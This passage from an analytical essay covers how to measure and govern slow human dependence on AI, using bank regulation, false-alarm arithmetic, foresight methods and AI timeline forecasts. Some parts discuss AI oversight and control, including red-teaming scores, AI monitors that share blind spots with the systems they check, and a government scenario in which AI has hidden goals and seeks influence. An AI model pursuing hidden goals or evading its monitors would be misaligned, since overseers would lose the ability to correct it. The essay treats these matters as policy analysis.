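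The cultural indicators are much weaker. One is the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI. Streaming and social media companies know what their users watch and read but publish little of this data, and software for detecting AI-written text makes many mistakes. Even perfect detection would miss AI's influence on a novelist who takes her plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself, or on a teenager when an algorithm chooses which human-made videos he sees.

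Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how many people have relationships with AI systems, and how deep these relationships are. Researchers can survey people, though some will not admit to having such relationships. They can also run experiments on how well leading models persuade people, but the results do not show how much the models persuade people in ordinary use. Measuring that requires examining real conversations, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. That study covered one week at one company, and a useful indicator would need the same measurement at every large developer for years.

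For the state, one proposal is to measure the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. The data go back decades, but they show a long-running rise. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 by 2020, almost entirely without AI, so a further rise would be weak evidence of AI's influence. AI might also make a long law easier for an ordinary reader to follow, which a page count would not measure.

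Another proposal is to track AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists don't show how much depends on each use, and they leave out most military and intelligence work. The missing military information is a serious gap if the concern is that a government might no longer need soldiers.

The last political indicator, how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, was controversial even before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. When they controlled for the views of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which makes their separate effects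 very hard to estimate. Still, researchers could repeat the study every ten years with the same method, and a change in the result might be informative even if the size of the effect at any one time is disputed.

Influence also moves between the three areas, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching where money turns into political power, such as in lobbying. American disclosure rules show who pays lobbyists and roughly what for, but not whether a person or an AI system worked out what to ask for.

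### Telling help from displacement

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. Usage figures cannot distinguish the two. Suppose officials in two tax offices sign letters drafted by software, and each office alters 5 per cent of the drafts. Officials in the first office read every letter and find little to correct, while those in the second have stopped reading and change only the occasional name.

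A supervisor could tell the offices apart by planting 50 drafts with known errors and counting how many the officials catch. Officials who catch 45 are still making the decisions, while those who catch only ten have handed most of them over, even though they sign every letter. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

Planted errors test attention and the withdrawal test measures skill, but an office could pass both and still have lost influence if the software chose which taxpayers got letters. To detect that, the supervisor would have to record who sets the office's priorities and how often people change them against the software's advice. This calls for judgement, so two careful supervisors might well disagree.

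### How bank regulators watch for a build-up

Banking has the best-developed system of indicators and triggers for risks that build up over years. Before 2008, supervisors mostly inspected banks one at a time, and each could look sound while all of them lent against overpriced houses. Macroprudential policy is the supervision of risks that build up across a whole sector rather than inside one firm.

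Its best-known public signal is the gap between credit and gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians add up what households and companies owe, divide by GDP and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. Under Basel III, the rules that banking regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, a wide gap is a reason to make banks hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The guidance suggests no extra capital for a gap of up to 2 percentage points and the full 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets from 10 points upwards. In between,

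buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8.

At a gap of 6 points, the buffer is 1.25 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with £400 billion of these assets would need another £5 billion of capital. When trouble comes, regulators can release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

Regulators must respond publicly to the formula's figure but still set the buffer themselves, an arrangement that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) calls "guided discretion". Britain's buffer rose to 2 per cent in July 2023 although its credit gap was negative. The Bank of England distrusted the gap because the boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend against which it is measured.

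Regulators also designate the banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system, and make them hold more capital. The international method scores each bank on its size, complexity, cross-border business and links to other banks, and on how easily others could replace its services. But a designation regime can change with the government. Mehta notes that the US council that designates important financial firms outside banking tightened its approach in 2023 and in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

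The gap between a measure and its trend would be a poor indicator of slow dependence. The statistical filter behind the credit gap counts a steady rise as part of the trend. If the share of tax returns that only software could assess had grown by exactly three percentage points a year for thirty years, the gap would have been zero every year. The credit gap detects credit booms because they are quick. Slow change has to be measured from a fixed starting point, such as the tax office's performance in the year before it bought the software.

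### Mehta's proposal for AI

Mehta wants to adapt the Basel framework to the AI systems that leading developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only on release. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group already responsible for acting on it. Regulators would also score each system and require stronger safeguards for higher scores.

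The main score is effective compute at risk, or ECAR, a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the number of computing operations used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system anyone in the sector has built. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

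In Mehta's example, an internal research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has wide access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it, which would give it a very low reach, except that it also writes to software that other systems rely on, so R is 0.15. These values give a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. If the developer had disclosed more, the ranges would have been narrower and the agent might have fallen below that tier.

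Two other scores cover testing and robustness. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the agent misbehave, but Mehta discounts hours worked by the developer's own staff or by outsiders with limited access. That leaves 588 hours, and the top tier requires 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for consistent behavior under pressure, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to cut the agent's link to the other software until an independent audit, stop adding users and tools, and submit to independent testing. All the thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the scheme.

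Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as the counterpart to the credit gap. It tracks how fast total ECAR is rising across the most important developers, and the results of tests for dangerous and autonomous abilities. Safeguards would tighten when the index rose and relax when it fell. The clearinghouse would also watch for weaknesses that developers share, such as a way of bypassing safeguards that works on two developers' models.

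### What carries over to slow dependence

Mehta designed the scheme for fast change, with measuring windows of weeks to a few quarters, and some of it would work badly over decades. Suppose a model reaches 2 million people when the most widely used model reaches 10 million, so R is 0.2. Ten years later it reaches 200 million and the leader reaches a billion, so R is still 0.2. People could therefore come to depend on AI a hundred times as much without the score changing. Mehta presents this moving scale as an advantage for comparing systems across a sector, and it may be one for that purpose.

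The surge index has a similar weakness, because it measures the rate of change, which matters less than the level when dependence builds slowly. By year fifteen the tax office's dependence had stopped growing, since nobody was left who could work without the software. The index would fall to zero at that point, and the regulators would relax the safeguards.

Other features would transfer well. A regulator could publish a reference figure for unaided human capacity and be required to respond to it publicly. If an organisation disclosed little, the regulator could assume the worst within the plausible range, as Mehta does. It could also designate suppliers by how hard they are to replace, as bank regulators partly do.

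Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. AI capability has no balance sheet that an auditor can check, no market continually reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can make emergency loans if a harmful system spreads. AI also changes so quickly that supervisors may have too little time to exercise judgement. This problem matters less for skills that take years to disappear. Human capacity may also be easier to audit than AI capability, since an auditor can ask thirty inspectors to assess thirty returns and mark the results.

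### Supervising shared suppliers

Suppose 100 banks each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average one bank a year has a failure, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one bank a year, but all 100 have a failure together on average once in 100 years, and adding more banks that use the model does not reduce that risk.

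Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, prove more general results of this kind in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that only limiting dependence on any single model beforehand can reduce it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action in time, and the numbers in their models are illustrative. When dependence builds slowly, there is usually time to intervene, so monitoring is more useful, provided it leads someone to limit the dependence while they still can.

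The dependence is already considerable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of general-purpose models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Even with equal shares, the three would contribute over 2,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some shared suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and European supervisors designated 19 critical technology providers that November. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. This is a sensible way to collect data, because a bank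 has little reason to understate a supplier's importance. The supervisors can inspect designated suppliers, demand information from them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties.

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the European list, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they set no timetable.

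Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which the Treasury designates, usually on the regulators' advice. The first four designations, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (Morrison Foerster) notes that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. As of early December, none of the nine designated firms was a specialist AI developer.

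Designation gives regulators fairly narrow powers. British oversight covers only particular services to the financial sector and, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, only their resilience. In Europe, some designated companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

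The European regime's first annual incident report attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). If the annual reports keep using the same method for twenty years, that figure could become a valuable indicator of how far banks depend on third parties.

Incident reports are better at recording sudden failures than gradual ones. Shelby gives the example of a bank whose AI model scores loan applications. The bank begins serving a new group of customers, and the model's scores for them become steadily less accurate. The model still scores every application on time, so the bank does not breach a rule based on downtime. Shelby recommends monitoring the model's accuracy and deciding in advance how inaccurate it must become before the service counts as having failed.

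Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions. A bank could follow this advice fully and be able to switch between three AI models within an hour, yet have no staff left who could judge whether a borrower would repay. Measuring the length of outages or the accuracy of the AI's answers would not detect this loss of skill. To cover slow dependence, regulators would also need to measure what firms can do without AI.

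### False alarms

Dependence on AI should rarely cross a dangerous level, so most alarms from even a fairly good indicator will be false. Suppose dependence in some sector has a 2 per cent chance of crossing that level each year, and an indicator detects 80 per cent of crossings but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. In 1,000 years there would be 20 crossings, of which the indicator would detect 16. It would also give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14 per cent, would be right.

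| Case | Alarms in 1,000 years | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator as described | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 1% | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| Two independent indicators must agree | 23 | 13 | 57% |
| Real crossings a quarter as common | 104 | 4 | 4% |

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of crossings. The last row shows how much depends on that rate. An official would see an alarm about once in nine years, and even in a decade with no real crossing, there would be a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. By the third false alarm, the official's successors might well be ignoring the alarms.

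Adding indicators can increase false alarms. With twenty independent indicators, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one would sound in 88 per cent of uneventful years. Requiring two to agree cuts false alarms sharply but lowers detection from 80 to 64 per cent. If both indicators draw on the same faulty survey, their agreement means very little.

An alarm that is right one time in seven can still be worth acting on. If the response always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile on average whenever its burden is less than about a seventh of that harm. Running a withdrawal test in one department would easily qualify, while banning the software nationwide probably would not. A first alarm should therefore lead to a response that imposes little burden, such as a closer look.

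Slow change also allows time to check a low reading against the next one. If the cause was a bad survey sample, the figure may recover the following year, but lost skills do not come back unaided. The decline continues during the wait, however, so the trigger has to be set higher. In the earlier bridge example, the number of engineers fell by a tenth each year, and the training programme could not reopen with fewer than 300. Suppose officials count the engineers once a year, wait for a second low count to confirm the first, and then need another year to reopen the programme. Up to three years could pass after the number fell below the trigger, so the trigger would have to be at 412 engineers, because 412 × 0.9³ is just over 300. Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of such thresholds as an open research question, so officials would have to guess the minimum and add a further margin.

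### Gaming and access to data

Once a number has consequences, the people it measures try to improve the number. Mehta describes how banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models. Regulators responded with a floor, which requires banks to use a figure that is at least 72.5 per cent of the one from a standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. For AI, Mehta proposes scoring autonomy and reach with standard tables, publishing the developer's own score next to the standard one, and carrying out audits with penalties for misreporting.

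Measures of human capacity can also be gamed. The tax office could keep 150 people on its list of qualified inspectors even though most had not assessed a return by hand for a decade. It could also send its ten best inspectors to every test. A surprise test of randomly chosen staff, run by someone from outside the office, would be much harder to rig. A developer has an even stronger incentive to game a measure, because a lower score could let it use its newest model sooner.

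Private companies hold most of the data that Kulveit and colleagues want. Outsiders can estimate some of it from public records, as Epoch AI does with chip ownership, but financial accounts do not show who makes a company's decisions. Regulators can also ask customers, as the European supervisors did. Insurers are another possible source, since they lose money if they misjudge how much AI their clients use. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool incident records and track their clients' exposure to advanced AI. At present, though, most AI risk falls under older policies that neither mention nor price it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. Insurers also pay only for losses and lawsuits, so claims records would not show that a client's staff have forgotten how to do something.

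Companies have some good reasons for withholding data, as well as bad ones. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety reporting system to spy on developers' work, demand hidden access to their models or punish companies that fell out of favour. Even a voluntary system set up with good intentions could later be misused by another government. Mehta would restrict by law what officials may do with the reports, exclude users' data and the models themselves, and make the system expire unless the legislature renewed it. But expiry could interrupt an indicator that needs thirty years of unbroken data. One solution would be to let the powers expire but have a statistical office continue the measurements.

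### Monitors that depend on AI

Regulators have their own reasons to adopt AI. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Without it, they could hardly read everything traders write. According to The Brussels Times, European Central Bank President Christine Lagarde said in autumn 2026 that the growth of AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may come to need still more AI to review AI's decisions.

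A regulator that uses the same model as the banks it supervises may overlook the same problems they do. Suppose a bank's software and the regulator's software each miss 20 per cent of bad loans. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of bad loans get past both. If their errors are identical, 20 per cent get past both, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed. Buying from a different supplier may not solve this, since two products can run on the same underlying model.

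AI can still do most of the monitoring if people check a random sample of its work without its help. The sample could be small. If the software misses 5 per cent of bad loans, examiners who review 100 known bad loans by hand have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one it missed. The regulator would have to keep enough examiners in practice to do this, and it should include their number among its indicators.

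## Foresight over decades

A count each January shows how many inspectors can still work without software, but deciding whether to train more also requires a view of what software will be able to do in 2040, which nobody knows. Foresight uses organised methods to explore several possible futures, so that decisions made now will still be sound in them. It differs from forecasting, which estimates how likely an outcome is.

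Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that software will be able to assess every tax return by 2040. A minister who treats that as certain may close the school that trains tax inspectors. A foresight team would also consider the other 30 per cent, and work out what the tax office would do if the software couldn't assess the hard returns and there were no inspectors to do it. The forecast suggests how much it is worth to keep the school open as a precaution.

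### How the methods work

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. A team agrees which sources to read, such as patents and job advertisements, and notes anything that doesn't fit current expectations. It ranks the findings by importance and uncertainty, discusses them with specialists, and repeats the search months later. For the EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026), a set of four stories about Europe's possible futures, researchers looked for such signals with some 90 experts. Most signals don't develop into larger changes. If one college drops its course on assessing returns by hand, that could be the start of a national decline in such courses or the result of a dispute over a lecturer's pay.

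The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects expert judgement without a meeting. Organisers send a questionnaire to a panel, whose members answer separately and anonymously. They then send back a summary of the answers and reasons, and each member can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for famous ones to back down. Two or more rounds usually bring the answers closer together. In a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the organisers try to map disagreements instead of settling them.

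Scenario planning produces a few contrasting accounts of the future. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes how the office's staff built their first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as AI's capability and who would have access to it, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. That gave 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

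Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works backwards. Suppose the tax office wants 30 inspectors in 2045 who can work without software. Training takes four years, so the last of them must start by 2041, and somebody must still be able to teach them then. If the last teacher is due to retire in 2038, the office has to train a replacement before that. The think tank CEPS used this method with 21 experts in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025). According to Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026), the group worked back from two pictures of 2045, one of a globally coordinated, market-driven world of rapid automation and one of a fragmented, government-led world with slower, people-centred innovation.

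Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions with clear answers. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The scores show which forecasters deserve attention, but a thirty-year question can't be scored until the thirty years have passed. Organisers can partly get round this by adding questions about the next year or two, though people who are good at those may not be good at long-range questions.

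### A Delphi study of European AI policy

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on how Europe should govern AI. In April 2024, the researchers invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

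The first questionnaire had 18 items. For eight of them, panel members rated how likely and how desirable a development was, each from one to five. For others, they ranked or chose between issues. They could explain every answer in writing. The second questionnaire had 12 items, mostly about how important particular policies were.

Respondents could pick up to three of eight AI risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Fifty-five per cent chose the concentration of power in AI companies, though not necessarily as the greatest danger. Disinformation came next with 46 per cent, followed by unfairness and discrimination with 41 per cent. Job losses and the erosion of citizens' knowledge each got 32 per cent, and the safety and security of advanced AI got 23 per cent.

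Twelve of the 22 respondents (55 per cent) chose concentration and ten chose disinformation. With a random sample of 22 European experts, the 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. This sample was not random, since nine in ten of the people invited did not answer the first round.

The panel often wanted things it did not expect to get. Strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 seemed desirable to 86 per cent of the panel, but likely to only 28 per cent. While 81 per cent thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, 86 per cent thought that undesirable. In the second round, 84 per cent rated money and staff for enforcement as important for keeping EU rules up to date. EU lawmakers have treated a definition of AI that doesn't depend on any particular technology as a main way to do this, but a smaller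 share of the panel, 61 per cent, rated it as important.

Agreement of this kind is good evidence of what a policy community believes, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. The panel's members read the same reports and work on the same laws, so their errors are probably not independent. Some were officials, who may naturally think that enforcement needs a bigger budget. The written reasons can still reveal arguments that an official has missed. Finding out whether power is concentrated requires data on chips and contracts.

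Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by letting new people join in the second round and not showing the panel its earlier answers in detail, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the others. Their threshold for consensus was also generous, because it combined neighbouring answers. For example, they recorded "high" consensus on whether governments would severely restrict large AI models within a few years, when 41 per cent thought this unlikely and another 41 per cent were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues point out that the panel's doubts were still justified, because governments have imposed no such restrictions.

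### Official scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of supervision. If it continues, they do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all kinds of thinking. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios, and gave no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

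The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 AI scenarios with five new ones in June 2026. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI affects jobs less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and has hidden goals that lead it to seek influence. Even in Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy and become less able to form human relationships. The office also lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm even if the technology does not improve dramatically.

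Both sets stop at 2030, apart from a short outlook to 2040 in the British one, so they cover a small part of a build-up that takes decades. European exercises look further ahead. In *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, Beckert and Cuhls discuss five scenarios for 2040 that experts wrote with European Commission officials. Europe catches up in AI in three of them. Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios for European research in *The futures of artificial intelligence* and name "acting under uncertainty" as a priority.

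AI scenarios also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their stalled scenario AI levels off at roughly the abilities it had then. AI has already passed that level. A stall is still possible, but a planner's stalled scenario should now start from what AI can do at the end of 2026.

There is little evidence that any of these exercises changed a decision. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first scenarios to stress-test policies and regularly ask for them. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions that its scenarios fed into an international report on AI safety. These are signs of use, but neither organisation names a policy that changed as a result. Such a change would be hard to see from outside, because nobody records what a minister would have decided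 without the workshop. A department could write down its preferred option beforehand and compare it with its later choice, which would take almost no effort.

The most famous success story comes from the oil company Shell, which had scenarios of a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. Many accounts credit them with helping Shell respond faster than its rivals. Pierre Wack, who led the work, wrote in 1985 that an earlier set of scenarios had been of little use for decisions because it mostly restated uncertainties that managers already knew about. Scenarios in which AI progress either slows or speeds up may be of little use for the same reason.

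### The record of long-range forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. He reported in 2005 that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than chance and did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Some people forecast much better in later tournaments, but most of the questions closed within about a year.

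Some slow processes are easier to predict. In the late 1950s the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Tetlock and colleagues revisited forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The number of people who can work without AI is probably also easier to predict, at least in part. An office knows its inspectors' ages and how many students it is training, so it can estimate how many inspectors it will have in fifteen years far better than it can estimate what AI will be able to do by then.

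Forecasts about AI have a poor record. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. More recent forecasts have been too cautious at least as often as too bold, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, that date had been 2060. When respondents in the 2023 survey were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

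### Revising a forecast in three months

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes forecasts of AI progress and revises them often. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they spread the remaining probability over many later years.

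The group then moved its forecasts later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded their prediction.

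In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, made few changes, though the three forecasters felt somewhat more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

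Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a score that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI that Lifland and colleagues use.

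Neither number is precise. METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be barely noticeable. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model. Suppose the forecasters had been 90 per cent sure of that model, and that the chance was 40 per cent under a rival model. The old model then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.036, and the rival has a weight of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. The forecasters' confidence in the old model should fall from 90 per cent to about 47 per cent. A large revision after one surprise can therefore be reasonable,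 and the group deserves credit for publishing its errors.

An official planning a training school can't revise the plan as easily as forecasters revise a forecast. Students who began a four-year course in December 2025, when the forecast was moving later, would still be in their first year when it moved sharply earlier. A decision with such long-lasting effects should not depend on which quarter's forecast the official happened to read.

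### Capability and institutions

On the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly. For example, a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. They want governments to find out which of these delays can safely be shortened, and to make society more resilient to AI's failures and misuse.

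Kapoor and colleagues also doubt many forecasts that rest on AI automating AI research. Most tests of that ability use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This criticism applies to METR's combined score, which relies mostly on checkable tasks, but less to some of the group's other evidence, such as Anthropic's own record of how much of its research work AI now does. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test improved agents every few months, which would help to settle this.

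Both groups could be right. AI could take over most research inside a few companies in 2027 while tax offices go on adopting older models for another fifteen years. Dependence would then build up slowly in most of the economy, leaving time to notice it. Reforms that remove delays in adoption would bring AI's benefits sooner but leave less time to notice dependence. A government that speeds up adoption therefore has a reason to start measuring earlier how well people work without AI.

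### If AI surpasses experts within a few years

Some people who expect rapid AI progress consider planning decades ahead pointless. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that happens, the assumptions behind a plan for 2045 may no longer hold by the time its first budget is approved.

Short AI timelines are a strong objection to plans that bring benefits only in the distant future. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that AI makes a plan irrelevant, a measure that takes effect after four years has a 41 per cent chance of mattering, but one that takes twenty years has about a 1 per cent chance. Anyone who takes short timelines seriously should prefer measures that start working soon.

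The argument is weaker against foresight in general. Even the most confident of these forecasters leaves a 35 per cent chance that AI won't reach that level before 2028, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues urge one. If governments took their advice, the slow build-up would again have years or decades to run. The group has also published a plan called *AI 2040*.

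Rapid progress can also make early preparation more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, when President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would not speed up to match, so they would have to agree on procedures beforehand. They could not leave all such problems to a superintelligent AI that reliably does what people want, because some would arise before such an AI exists and some solutions work only if people begin early. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will hold it.

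Keeping a small staff of tax inspectors would cost little. They will make no difference if people lose control of AI in 2028, but they would be worth having in most other scenarios.

### One policy in three futures

In *AI Preparedness*, the think tank CFG assesses twenty policy options for Europe against five scenarios, from a plateau to a takeoff, to find policies that suit several futures. The same kind of test works for a single office. Suppose a country's tax office has 300 inspectors, loses a tenth of them each year, and trains 30 replacements. It is about to buy software and wants to train only three inspectors a year. That would sustain 30 inspectors in the long run, who would check a sample of returns by hand. The alternative is to close the school that trains them.

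In the fast scenario, the software outperforms the best inspector on every return within three years. In the stalled scenario, it never learns to handle the hardest third of returns, so the office always needs 100 inspectors. In the slow scenario, it improves gradually for thirty years, and then the supplier goes bankrupt. The table gives the number of inspectors who can work without software, ignoring students already in training.

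| Scenario | School closed | Three new inspectors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, after 3 years | 219 | 219 |
| Stalled, after 15 years | 62 | 83 |
| Slow, after 30 years | 13 | 41 |

The policy does best in the slow scenario. With the school closed, the office would have 13 people left, all of whom would have worked there for more than thirty years and would soon retire. With the small school, the office would have 41 people, most of them trained since the software arrived, and could start rebuilding.

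In the fast scenario, the school makes no difference to the count because nobody can finish a four-year course in three years. The office still has more than 200 people who know the work, but it needs to keep some of them in practice, so it should start the hand-checked sample in the first year. The checks would catch obvious departures from the law, but they might miss subtle errors by software that is better at the job than the checkers.

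The policy fails in the stalled scenario, because the number of inspectors drops below 100 in year thirteen, only two years later than if the school had closed. The office can fix this by testing the software on hard returns in year five. If the software still can't handle them, the school raises its intake to ten a year, and the first larger class joins the staff in year nine. The number of inspectors then falls towards 100 without going below it.

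Keeping the full school open would also work in all three futures, but the office would train ten times as many people, and in two of those futures it would not need most of them. The amended policy is much cheaper, and the office can put off the larger intake until year nine. If it waits until year ten, it will run short of inspectors before the first class graduates.

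## Responses and how to sustain them

A government can fairly easily adopt most measures that might slow the build-up of AI-related influence, but a later government can drop them just as easily. Training three inspectors a year is cheap, for example, but the tax office has to keep doing it for thirty years, through seven or eight elections. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose several such measures, write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

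### Against concentration

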